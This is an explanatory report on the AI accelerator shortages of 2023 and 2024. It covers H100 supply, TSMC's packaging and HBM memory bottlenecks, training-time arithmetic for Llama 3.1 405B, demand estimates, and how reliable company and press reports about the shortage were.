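# GPU shortages at AI companies in 2023 and 2024 and their effect on frontier AI development

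## What are AI accelerators, and what counts as a shortage?

In 2023 and 2024, companies developing large AI models, and the cloud providers that rented computers to them, wanted more specialised chips than manufacturers could deliver. They most wanted the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company Nvidia. Some of these companies said the scarcity delayed their products and research. It is harder to establish whether it also delayed frontier models, which are among the most capable in the world when released. The answer depends on what the chips do and what counts as a shortage.

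An AI accelerator is a chip for doing the arithmetic that AI models require. These models consist of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in large grids. Running a model means multiplying those grids by other grids that represent the input and adding up the results. Most of the multiplications are independent of one another, so a chip that performs thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. Nvidia's H100 does this work with 528 Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers and add the products to a running total (Nvidia, 2022). Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and call the amount used or available "compute".

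Nvidia began shipping the A100 in June 2020 and its successor, the H100, in late 2022. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI, attributes roughly 80% of Nvidia's AI-chip revenue in 2023 and 2024 to the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory. Google designs its own accelerators, tensor processing units (TPUs), with the chip company Broadcom. It trains and runs its models on them and rents them to customers such as the AI developer Anthropic. Google therefore depended less on Nvidia than its rivals did, although TPUs need the same advanced packaging (CoWoS) and stacked memory (HBM) as Nvidia's chips.

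These chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them means little. You et al. convert each type into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations, which are fast but low-precision, by the H100's. An A100 comes to about 0.32, so a batch of 147,645 A100s counts as 46,554 H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory and networking, and the real gap between two chips varies with the job. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a widely read account of the market that relied partly on anonymous industry sources, put the H100 at about 2.3 times the speed of an A100 for training in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.5 times for running finished models. A total in H100-equivalents therefore gives a fair idea of a fleet's size but doesn't reliably show how fast a particular model would train on it.

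### Why training takes thousands of linked chips

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has the best-documented large training run of the period. The model was near the frontier at the time, and Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page ranks it second of the 67 models tracked at its release. Meta published the run's hardware, compute and failures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Outsiders have only estimates from second-hand reports for OpenAI's GPT-4.

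The model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill more than ten chips. Training needs much more memory, because the chips must also hold the corrections to each parameter and intermediate results. Time is a bigger problem than memory, since a single H100 running at a realistic speed would need about 3,000 years to finish the calculation.

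Meta divided the work among up to 16,384 H100s. The eight GPUs in each server split each grid of numbers between them, sixteen such servers in a chain each took some of the model's 126 layers, and 128 copies of this chain processed different text at the same time (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384). After every step, the copies had to combine their results before any could continue. All this communication makes the network nearly as important as the chips. Inside a server, Nvidia's NVLink connections give each H100 a total bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second. Meta connected the servers with links of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, in a cluster of 24,000 GPUs within one building.

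Because the chips work in sync, one slow GPU can hold back thousands, and one failed GPU may force the whole job to restart from its last saved state. In one 54-day stretch, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and traced some 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. With automated recovery, Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

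A developer that needs 16,000 GPUs needs them in a large block, in one place or very well connected, for months. The same number scattered in small lots over many sites is much less useful. According to *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, startups training language models in 2023 were asking for such blocks of H100s, connected by InfiniBand, a fast type of network between servers. A cloud provider could therefore have idle GPUs that did not meet these startups' needs.

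### Inference draws on the same chips

Training produces the model, and inference is running the finished model to answer users. For each token (a word or piece of a word), inference takes only a forward pass through the network. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters. By the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as inference.

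Running a model also requires far fewer chips to work together than training it. Llama 3.1 405B took more than 16,000 H100s to train, but according to Nvidia it fits on a single server with eight H200s. In an explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Meta said it also stored the parameters in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory they need, so that the model could run on one server.

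A popular product needs many inference servers, but they can work independently, an operator can add them a few at a time, and older chips will often do. Cloud executives quoted in *Nvidia H100 GPUs* expected customers to train on H100s and move their A100s to inference. Too little capacity for inference leads to usage limits, slow answers and postponed features, while too little for training leads to a later or smaller model. A company that does both has to divide its GPUs between them, so its complaint about a GPU shortage isn't enough to tell which activity was short of them.

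### How long a training run takes

The link between chips and time is simple arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* multiplies training time, number of chips, peak speed and utilisation to get total compute. Rearranged, that gives:

**training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation)**

Training a standard language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each training token. The forward pass uses two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass uses four. Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in Meta's paper.

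Peak speed is the input most likely to cause errors in an estimate of training time. Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 in the 16-bit format that Meta used, but this figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips some of the numbers in a grid and doubles the nominal rate. Ordinary training does not benefit from sparsity. Nvidia uses 989 trillion in its benchmarking instructions for Llama 3.1 405B. Using the data sheet's figure instead makes the estimated training time half as long as it should be.

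Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves. Chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and the work never divides quite evenly, so large runs typically reach 30–50%. Meta reported 43% on 8,192 GPUs, 41% on 16,384, and 38% in a late stage with very long texts. With 40% as a round figure:

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,384 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40) ≈ 5.9 million seconds ≈ 68 days

Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page reproduces, gives 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model (one GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour), or 78 days on 16,384 GPUs. The formula's estimate was 68 days. Interruptions explain part of the difference, since 68 days of training would take about 75 if just over 90% of the time was useful. The rest may be work after the main run, which the figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations leaves out. An error of about ten days is tolerable for a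 formula with four inputs, but it is worth keeping in mind when using the formula to date a model whose developer has published none of them.

With half the chips, the run would take twice as long, or 136 days. In practice the increase would be slightly smaller, because smaller clusters lose less time to coordination. At the 43% utilisation that Meta measured on 8,192 GPUs, the run would take 126 days. With 16,384 A100s, which peak at 312 trillion operations per second, it would take about 215 days at the utilisation used for the 136-day estimate.

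Computing requirements grew quickly. In early 2023 Meta trained LLaMA 65B on 2,048 A100s in about 21 days. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) puts the utilisation for that run at 49%. At the same efficiency, the same machines would have needed nearly four years to train Llama 3.1 405B. Across the industry, faster chips and longer runs covered only part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of that growth among the top ten models to the use of more chips.

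### What counts as a shortage

A shortage exists when buyers want more of something at the seller's price than the seller can supply. Something other than price then has to determine who gets it. For H100s, that was largely allocation, the share of output that Nvidia assigned to each customer, together with waiting. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* says that Nvidia raised prices somewhat and could have kept raising them until demand fell to match supply, but in the end it chose whom to supply.

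If Nvidia had raised prices until demand matched supply, there would have been no shortage in this sense. The same H100s would have gone to different buyers, and the supply would not have grown, at least until new production capacity opened. A queue is therefore evidence of how the chips were divided among buyers, but only weak evidence of whether the world as a whole had enough compute to train a given model.

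Demand at the market price is also hard to observe. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* added up what the main buyers might want and estimated a total of about 432,000 H100s, worth about $15 billion. It acknowledged that this total was guesswork and counted some chips twice, once for the cloud provider and once for the customer renting from it. A company's statement that it would like more GPUs is even weaker evidence, since nearly any AI company would say so in nearly any year.

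Reports of the shortage often run together four complaints that have different consequences.

**No chips at any price** means that a buyer with money can't find a seller. In August 2023, by the same account, companies looking for hundreds or thousands of H100s found Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud effectively out of capacity, and Amazon's cloud close to it. The complaint is seldom literally true, because a buyer might still get a handful of GPUs, older ones, or a place in next year's queue. But these may not be enough for someone planning a large training run.

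A buyer with **too few chips** gets only some of what it asked for. By the formula, a developer with half the chips used to train Llama 3.1 405B would finish the same training run 68 days later. It could instead keep its deadline and halve the compute, so outsiders would see a somewhat weaker model but no delay. Meta had a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, which it fitted to its small test runs. At half the compute, that rule suggests a model of roughly 290 billion parameters trained on 11 or 12 trillion tokens.

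**Chips can arrive too late.** The developer receives its full order, but only after a long lead time, the wait between order and delivery. The resulting delay to a training run can be shorter than the lead time if the developer starts with the chips it has. Suppose a developer has 8,192 H100s and expects another 8,192 in 60 days. If it waits for the full set, it finishes on day 128. If it starts immediately with the first half and adds the rest when they arrive, it finishes on about day 98, 30 days behind a rival that had all the chips from the start. This requires enlarging the cluster partway through a run, which seems possible given Meta's figures for 8,192 and 16,384 GPUs.

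Chips can be for sale but **too expensive**, so that a buyer cannot afford them or does not think them worth the money. A server with eight H100s cost roughly $300,000 to $380,000 in 2023, so the 2,048 servers for a training run on Meta's scale would have cost between $600 million and $800 million, excluding the building and most of the network. Scarcity may have pushed that price up, but a startup that could not raise the money would have gone without the cluster even in a well-supplied market, unless plentiful chips had been far cheaper.

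## Why could suppliers not meet demand?

H100s were scarce in 2023 mainly because packaging, the late manufacturing step that joins the processor to its memory, could not expand as fast as orders did. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the contract manufacturer of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, had spare capacity to make the processors but not enough to package them. The memory was also in short supply. TSMC roughly doubled its packaging capacity within about a year, but demand still exceeded it, and the shortage lasted longer than the company had forecast.

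### From wafer to server

TSMC makes the H100's processor die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, at Fab 18 in Tainan, using a 5-nanometre process adapted for Nvidia. The die measures 814 square millimetres, and roughly 60 fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. In *AI Capacity Constraints*, a supply-chain analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) concluded that die production did not limit H100 output. Demand for PC, smartphone and ordinary data-centre chips had slumped, which left more than 30% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity idle. Nvidia ordered H100 wafers well before it could use them, and TSMC stored them almost finished until the later production stages had capacity.

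The package also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A GPU can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, and ordinary memory delivers data too slowly for large models. To make HBM, manufacturers stack eight layers of memory on a base chip and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. Each stack exchanges data over 1,024 lines at once, 16 times as many as a standard DDR5 memory module. An H100 uses five stacks of 16 gigabytes each, for a total of 80 gigabytes.

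Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to raise its output to more than 400,000 H100s a quarter. At five stacks of HBM per GPU, 400,000 H100s need two million stacks, which contain 16 million layers of memory. Stacking and packaging these layers is the hardest part of making HBM. In mid-2023 only the South Korean company SK Hynix was shipping HBM3, the generation that most H100s use, in volume. It had over 95% of the market. Samsung planned to start shipping in the second half of the year, and the American company Micron was still working on the previous generation. Patel and colleagues described the supply of HBM as limited but growing.

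TSMC then joins the die and the memory by a method called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). It sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with very fine wiring, and mounts the interposer on a base that connects to the circuit board. HBM needs more connections, over shorter distances, than a circuit board alone could carry. The interposer holds both the die and the memory, and it is too large for TSMC's equipment to print in one exposure, so TSMC prints it in adjoining sections. It is only about 100 micrometres thick, so larger interposers are more likely to crack.

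TSMC packaged nearly all advanced AI accelerators, including AMD's GPUs and Amazon's own chips, on the same lines as Nvidia's H100. Developers that ordered a rival chip instead of the H100 therefore still had to wait for TSMC's packaging.

Finished GPUs go to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Most large buyers wanted servers with eight H100s, and in August 2023 *Nvidia H100 GPUs* described lead times as terrible for these servers but good for four-GPU ones. Buyers who wanted InfiniBand to link the servers had to get it from Nvidia too. Assembly is also a large job. According to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's GPU boom continues, projects Q1 revenue of $24 billion*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February 2024 that a GPU system of the H100's generation had 35,000 parts and weighed 70 pounds.

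### Why output could not jump

A new order would have taken months to fill even if every stage of production had free capacity. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* estimated that it took six months from the start of production until a chip was ready for sale, including packaging and testing. Its author, Clay Pascal, got this figure from a conversation and asked readers to confirm it.

TSMC's timetable for a later process makes the estimate plausible. On its April 2024 earnings call, TSMC (2024) said that its 2-nanometre process would enter production in the last quarter of 2025 and bring in meaningful revenue from around the end of March 2026. The gap is three to six months, and chief executive C. C. Wei attributed it to manufacturing time and the steps that follow. However, a newer process may well be slower than the one used for the H100.

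Customers waited about as long as manufacturing took. Pascal thought that a startup ordering 5,000 H100s in August 2023 would get 2,000 to 4,000 after four or five months and the rest after about six. Some server makers also waited six months for their chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *TSMC says chip packaging shortage is constraining processor supply* (2023), which took the figure from the news site Quartz. These waits can overlap with the six months of manufacturing, so adding the two together would count some of the time twice.

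Nvidia's sales rose with a similar lag. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $3.6 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2023 and $4.3 billion in the next, then more than doubled to $10.3 billion in the quarter from May to July. A production chain about six months long could explain this delay, but so could customers taking a few months to decide how much to order.

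Building new capacity takes much longer than filling an order. In June 2023 TSMC opened a packaging plant in Zhunan with enough floor space to process perhaps a million wafers a year using CoWoS and related methods, but Patel and colleagues pointed out that it was still far from having the machines to process that many. TSMC could convert some of its equipment for packaging smartphone chips, but only for some of the steps in CoWoS. It also planned another packaging plant, costing nearly $2.9 billion and rumoured to open in 2027.

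Specialist packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor offered similar methods but were slow to expand. Industry analysts cited in *TSMC* (Shilov, 2023), an article for the technology site AnandTech, said this was because advanced packaging needs a lot of capital and its failures are expensive. A packager that spoils an ordinary processor loses one chip, but a fault in a package with several processor dies and eight memory stacks can waste hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of parts. The packager earns little on those parts, so the risk is hard to justify.

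TSMC had commercial reasons for caution too. In July 2023 it expected its revenue for the year to fall by about 10%, and it was keeping capital spending towards the lower end of its planned $32–36 billion. Processors for AI servers brought in only about 6% of its revenue. An analyst asked how the company knew demand was real when customers were booking capacity so aggressively. Chairman Mark Liu answered that nobody could extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" into the long term, and that TSMC could not predict whether demand would keep rising or level off in 2024.

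The slump elsewhere in the chip industry freed capacity for processor dies but did little to ease the shortage of packaging or memory. CoWoS packaging and HBM already served mostly AI customers, and Patel and colleagues estimated that AI demand had used up all their spare capacity by the first quarter of 2023. Each H100 needs one die, five working memory stacks and one interposer, so a shortage of any one part limits how many can be made. Nvidia had a store of unfinished wafers as a result.

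Nvidia tried to secure more supply by committing money in advance. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said in May 2023 that the company had already bought substantially more supply for the second half of the year. By late January 2024 it had $16.1 billion in purchase commitments for inventory and manufacturing capacity and another $5.0 billion in prepaid supply agreements, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*. Such commitments shift some of the risk of overbuilding from the supplier to Nvidia. Nvidia's supply-related commitments grew after the shortage period, to $95.2 billion by January 2026, according to its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*.

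### TSMC's forecasts of relief

TSMC identified CoWoS capacity as the bottleneck early and never changed that explanation. In the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), held in July, Wei said that the company had no problem making the dies, but CoWoS capacity was very tight and TSMC could hardly meet all its customers' needs. He expected some relief "probably towards the end of next year" (2024), and the company planned to double its CoWoS capacity that year.

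Liu was more specific in an interview with Nikkei that September. "It is not the shortage of AI chips," Shilov quotes him as saying. "It is the shortage of our CoWoS capacity." Liu said that demand for CoWoS had tripled in a year and that TSMC was trying to meet about 80% of customers' needs. He expected the shortage to ease in a year and a half, or around March 2025. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023), which draws on a Taiwanese newspaper, also reports that he blamed a sudden threefold rise in demand.

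The 80% figure suggests a smaller gap than AI companies' complaints did. If TSMC was meeting 80% of needs, a quarter more capacity would have met all of them, and TSMC planned to double its capacity in 2024. But its customers were chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD. Demand from a startup that no cloud provider could supply might not have appeared in Nvidia's forecast to TSMC, in which case it would not have counted in the unmet 20%. Liu also said only that TSMC was trying to meet 80% of needs, and neither he nor the reports of the interview explained how the company measured them.

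TSMC expanded capacity as promised over the next year, but the expected end of the shortage moved later. In January 2024 Wei said that TSMC still could not offer enough advanced packaging and would not be able to until at least some time in 2025, according to Lincoln Daily News' *TSMC bullish on AI demand, forecasts 20% revenue growth this year* (2024). In April he expected capacity to more than double that year but still fall short of demand, even with help from outside packaging companies.

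In July 2024 Wei said that CoWoS capacity was "not enough and in great shortage" and warned that this would limit his customers' growth (*Q2 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2024). On the same call, he said he hoped that supply and demand would balance "in 2025 or 2026" (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The forecast had slipped by about a year, possibly two, in twelve months. TechPowerUp reported that in October TSMC said it would double CoWoS capacity in both 2024 and 2025, but that demand would still exceed it. TechPowerUp also carried a forecast from that month that capacity would be more than 40,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024 and at least 80,000 in 2026.

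TSMC underestimated how quickly demand for AI processors would grow. In July 2023, it expected processors for AI servers to grow from 6% of its revenue to a "low teens" percentage over five years. In April 2024, it expected them to reach the low teens that same year and exceed 20% by 2028. Its September 2023 forecast that the shortage would ease within 18 months was based on expectations of demand that were out of date within months.

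TSMC's statements are good evidence about packaging, because the company ran the packaging lines and was admitting to investors that it could not meet its customers' demand. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the supply chain, because TSMC does not make HBM and its statements do not show whether there would have been enough memory if packaging had grown faster. Patel and colleagues called CoWoS "the real bottleneck" but named both CoWoS and HBM as the parts of the chain that could not keep up. TSMC also judged demand partly from its customers' orders, which may have exceeded what they needed.

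### How large was the gap?

Pascal's estimate that buyers wanted about 432,000 H100s, worth $15 billion, rested on guesses about individual buyers. He assumed that OpenAI wanted 50,000, the AI startup Inflection 22,000, and Anthropic, Mistral, Character.AI and the defence company Helsing 10,000 each. He gave the four big cloud providers 30,000 each and the smaller ones 100,000 in total. For Meta he wrote "maybe 25k", but added that he had heard 100,000 or more. His total includes the 100,000 he had heard for Meta, and using 25,000 instead would lower it by about a sixth, to 357,000.

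Pascal admitted to some double counting, and its effect can be roughly estimated from his own lists. He counts 92,000 H100s for OpenAI, Inflection, Anthropic and Character.AI, which he names as customers of clouds that he also counts. Without those GPUs, his total falls to 340,000, or to 265,000 with the lower figure for Meta. He also left out Chinese companies and the financial firms that were placing their own orders, which would have raised the total.

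He also cautioned that many buyers would upgrade gradually and that Nvidia was quickly raising production. The total includes GPUs that buyers were already receiving, so it does not measure unmet demand. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, told Pascal that the company would have all 22,000 of its H100s running by December.

Pascal compared his $15 billion with Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $4.28 billion from February to April 2023. At that rate Nvidia would have needed about ten and a half months to deliver the H100s, even if it had sold nothing else. But production was already rising steeply. Pascal guessed that data-centre revenue for May to July would be around $8 billion, and Nvidia (2023) reported $10.32 billion.

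| Quarter | Nvidia's data-centre revenue ($ billion) | Change from previous quarter ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 – January 2023 | 3.6 | – |
| February – April 2023 | 4.3 | +0.7 |
| May – July 2023 | 10.3 | +6.0 |
| August – October 2023 | 14.5 | +4.2 |
| November 2023 – January 2024 | 18.4 | +3.9 |
| February – April 2024 | 22–23 (estimate) | about +4 |
| May – July 2024 | about 26.2 | about +4 |
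| August – October 2024 | about 30.7 | about +4.5 |
| November 2024 – January 2025 | 35.6 | about +4.9 |

The figures up to January 2024 and the last figure, from Nvidia (2025), are Nvidia's own. Nvidia (2025) also reports that the last figure was 16% higher than the previous quarter's, which implies about $30.7 billion for August to October 2024. Statista (2024) reports that the figure for May to July 2024 was 154% higher than a year earlier, which implies about $26.2 billion.

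Nvidia's total revenue was $30.0 billion in May to July 2024, up 15% from the previous quarter, according to a copy of its release (Nomad76, 2024, *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for Second Quarter Fiscal 2025*). Total revenue for February to April was therefore about $26 billion. Data centres brought in 83% of revenue in the quarter before that and 87% in the quarter after, so their revenue for February to April was probably between $22 billion and $23 billion.

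Demand for GPUs kept growing as Nvidia sold more, because new companies entered the market and existing ones planned larger clusters. From August 2023 to January 2024, Nvidia sold nearly $33 billion of data-centre products, more than twice Pascal's $15 billion. These sales should have cleared most of a fixed backlog, but in February 2024 Huang still expected demand to exceed supply through the year, CIO Dive reported.

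After the jump in mid-2023, revenue rose by a fairly constant $4–5 billion each quarter. A company would grow this way if it sold everything it could make and its suppliers added capacity steadily. Sales limited only by demand would probably have grown less evenly, although the pattern does not prove there was a shortage.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of how many GPUs Nvidia delivered. It includes networking equipment and other chips, and it rises when customers buy more expensive products. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 63% to 76% in the year to January 2024. The number of GPUs delivered therefore probably grew more slowly than revenue. Epoch AI's estimates of the world's AI computing capacity are a better guide to deliveries.

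### Early and duplicate orders

Some of the demand came from fear of the shortage. Pascal reported that companies were ordering GPUs before they needed them because they worried they couldn't get them later. An executive at a cloud provider told him that scarcity made GPUs look like a competitive advantage, so companies hoarded them, which made them scarcer. Long lead times make this reasonable for each buyer. If a cluster takes six months to arrive, a company that expects to train a large model next year has to order well before it knows how large the model will be, and ordering too few GPUs would delay it more than ordering too many.

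Other buyers had no clear use for the GPUs. Patel and colleagues described a rush to buy them for products without a proven market. They knew of more than a dozen large companies trying to train language models on their own data, and they reported that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were each seeking hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs. The Chinese company ByteDance was supposedly ordering more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips before American export rules tightened. These orders were speculative, but the buyers intended to take delivery, so the orders added to real demand for chips in 2023.

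Duplicate orders inflate demand differently, because the buyer plans to cancel some of them. Pascal described startups that asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for H100s, could not get enough, and then asked CoreWeave, Oracle, Lambda and others. Suppose a startup needs 1,000 GPUs and asks five providers for all of them, and each provider includes the request in its forecast to Nvidia. Nvidia then sees demand for 5,000 GPUs, but the startup drops its requests for the other 4,000 once one provider delivers.

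Nvidia had ways of limiting duplicate orders. According to Pascal, when a cloud provider asked for a large batch, Nvidia wanted to know which customer would use it. The same customer's name in several requests would have revealed the duplication. Nvidia also preferred buyers who committed more money up front, and deposits make duplicate orders expensive. Huang told analysts in February 2024 that the company tried to avoid allocating chips unnecessarily. "Why allocate something when the data center's not ready," he asked, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. His remark suggests that customers asked for GPUs before they had anywhere to put them. But Nvidia had an interest in assuring investors that its orders were sound.

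Nobody has published a count of duplicate or early orders, so the best evidence is what happened as supply improved. By January 2024, Nvidia's purchase commitments had fallen from the previous quarter because lead times for certain components had shortened. Shorter waits give buyers less reason to order early and prompt those with duplicate orders to cancel the extras. If most of the demand had come from early or duplicate orders, Nvidia's sales should have stalled or dropped during 2024. Instead, its quarterly data-centre revenue rose another 93% over the year after January 2024, even though customers had reason to wait for Blackwell, a new generation of GPUs they knew was coming.

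Duplicate orders therefore cannot have made up most of the apparent demand, unless new customers replaced cancelled orders almost immediately. Sales figures are much less useful for detecting hoarding, because Nvidia earned the same revenue from a GPU that sat unused for six months as from one that went straight into a training run. Meanwhile, another developer had to do without the unused GPU.

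## Which companies reported shortages, and how reliable are the reports?

The best-known statement about the shortage came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing, he said "we're so short on GPUs, the less people use our products, the better". He was responding to Senator Jon Ossoff's warning that companies whose revenue depends on screen time tend to design products that maximise engagement, even among children. Altman had first replied that OpenAI tried not to do this, and immediately after mentioning the shortage he added that OpenAI did not have an advertising-based business.

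Altman brought up GPUs to support a point about OpenAI's incentives. He did not say how many the company lacked or what it had postponed for want of them. He was talking about people using finished products (inference), so his remark is little evidence about training. Part of it would have been true even with plenty of GPUs. Later in the hearing, he told Senator Cory Booker that OpenAI's money came from ChatGPT subscribers and from developers who paid to use its models. Subscribers pay the same monthly fee however many questions they ask, but every answer uses computing time, so heavier use by a subscriber raises OpenAI's costs without raising its revenue.

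Press reports of the testimony were stronger than what Altman said. Mint (2023), an Indian business newspaper, reported that Altman preferred ChatGPT to have fewer users because of a lack of processors. He had talked about people using OpenAI's products less, without singling out ChatGPT. Fox Business' *Surging demand for AI creating shortage of high-powered chips* went further, reporting that he told Congress the lack of GPUs was making it difficult for ChatGPT to handle its workload. In his answer to Ossoff, Altman did not say that ChatGPT was struggling. He made a half-joking remark about OpenAI's incentives, but readers of the Fox Business article would have thought the company had admitted to a fault in its service.

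### Ranking the sources

Official records and securities filings are the most reliable sources for what someone said. Anyone can check the exact words, and witnesses under oath and companies reporting to US regulators can face legal penalties for false statements. Microsoft's *Annual Report* for the year to June 2023 is the most widely cited filing on GPU supply.

Earnings calls are slightly less reliable. Investors can sue executives over misleading statements, and the company usually publishes a transcript, but executives choose what to emphasise and often answer without preparation. They face less risk for their other public remarks. Elon Musk would have faced no penalty for exaggerating when he commented on GPUs at a Wall Street Journal event in May 2023, in remarks quoted by Mint. The same is true of most of what chip and cloud executives told the technology site VentureBeat that August.

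Much of the evidence on Amazon and Google in early 2023 comes from *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI that summarises reporting by The Information. The start-up Humanloop's account of a meeting Altman held in London is also second-hand. Second-hand accounts may leave out a date or condition that mattered.

Anonymous press reports are the least reliable, because readers cannot tell how the sources knew or what they stood to gain. Mint, for example, cited unnamed people when it reported that start-ups seeking servers from the cloud provider Oracle in early 2023 learned that Elon Musk had taken much of its spare capacity.

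This ranking reflects how far to trust each source's wording, not how much information it contains. Altman's testimony ranks highest but includes only one sentence about GPUs. Microsoft's earnings calls are less formal but much more informative, because executives tied the shortage to revenue and forecasts.

| Date | Speaker | Wording (paraphrased where not in quotation marks) | Kind of source | What was short |
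|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds | Rising demand caught them off guard | Second-hand: *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage* | GPU servers, and power in some regions |
| Spring 2023 | Google Cloud | It could meet nearly all customer demand | Second-hand: *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage* | Very little |
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "we're so short on GPUs" | Sworn testimony: Senate Judiciary Committee | GPUs, apparently for inference |
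| 23 May 2023 | Elon Musk | GPUs are "considerably harder to get than drugs" | Public remark: Mint | GPUs |
| May 2023 | Sharon Zhou, Lamini | "Because there is a shortage, it's about who you know" | Press quotation: Mint | GPUs |
| July 2023 | Microsoft | Data centres depend on the availability of GPUs, among other things | Securities filing: Microsoft | Nothing stated |
| August 2023 | Charlie Boyle, Nvidia | Nvidia is "building plenty" | Interview: VentureBeat | Other components, not GPUs |
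| August 2023 | Brannin McBee, CoreWeave | "a massive backlog of client demand" | Interview: VentureBeat | Data centres with GPUs |
| 24 October 2023 | Amy Hood, Microsoft | Growth beat forecasts through "increased GPU capacity" | Earnings call: Microsoft | GPUs, by implication |
| 25 April 2024 | Amy Hood, Microsoft | AI demand is "a bit higher than our available capacity" | Earnings call: Microsoft | AI capacity |
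| 30 July 2024 | Amy Hood, Microsoft | "existing AI capacity constraints" | Earnings call: Microsoft | AI capacity |
| July 2024 | Microsoft | "limited suppliers for certain device and datacenter components" | Securities filing: Microsoft | Nothing stated |
| 30 October 2024 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft | "DCs don't get built overnight" | Earnings call: Microsoft | Data centres, power, leased capacity |

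### Microsoft's annual reports

In its 2023 report, Microsoft said its data centres depended on "permitted and buildable land, predictable energy, networking supplies, and servers, including graphics processing units". The sentence appears in the description of the company's operations and again in a warning about possible outages. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Emphasizes Importance of GPU Supply for AI*, which cites CNBC, the report had three passages on GPUs, while the previous year's had none.

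The new mentions show that GPUs had become important enough for Microsoft to list among its main dependencies, but the company did not say that GPUs were scarce. Its warnings were all about what might happen. It gave the move to clean energy, environmental regulation and geopolitical disruption as examples of what could affect cost or availability. Elsewhere it warned that certain components had few suppliers, that competitors bought from the same ones, and that "industry shortages" might leave it without enough data-centre capacity.

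News reports blurred the distinction between a possible shortage and an actual one. Fox Business wrote that Microsoft's annual report pointed to "the shortage of GPUs" as a potential risk, which implies that Microsoft had confirmed a shortage. VentureBeat put "critical raw material for its fast-growing cloud business" in quotation marks, as though Microsoft had called GPUs that, but the phrase is not in the filing's sentence on GPUs. MediaPost's *Microsoft Warns Of Possible Service Interruptions If AI Chips Become Scarce* used almost the same words without quotation marks, so the phrase was probably a reporter's paraphrase.

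Microsoft kept the sentence on GPUs in its 2024 report but rewrote the warning about supply problems. The 2023 version began with defects in products such as Xbox consoles and Surface devices, and did not mention the limited number of suppliers until its third paragraph. The 2024 version began with the limited number of suppliers, then added a sentence about expanding server capacity to meet growing demand for AI, and moved the hardware defects to the end. Microsoft seems to have become more concerned about the supply of components, but it still described shortages only as a possibility.

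At about the same time, Hood, the finance chief, told investors on an earnings call that the company already had AI capacity constraints. The lack of such an admission in the annual report is therefore not evidence that supply was adequate. Companies write risk factors to warn investors about what could go wrong and to remain accurate under many conditions, so these lists are better evidence of a company's concerns than of conditions in its data centres.

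### From GPUs to data centres and power

On Microsoft's call in October 2023, Hood reported that revenue from Azure, its cloud business, had grown by 29% in a year, with AI services contributing about three percentage points. Growth was higher than expected, which she attributed mainly to "increased GPU capacity and better-than-expected GPU utilization", according to Microsoft's transcript.

This may be the best public evidence that customers were waiting for GPUs. Microsoft installed more of them and sold more than it had forecast within the same quarter, which would be unlikely if demand had already been met. Hood was also explaining good results, so she didn't need an excuse. Her mention of utilisation makes this evidence a little less clear, because it implies that Microsoft had expected its GPUs to be less busy than they were. Some may have been idle because they were in lots too small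 for the customers who were waiting.

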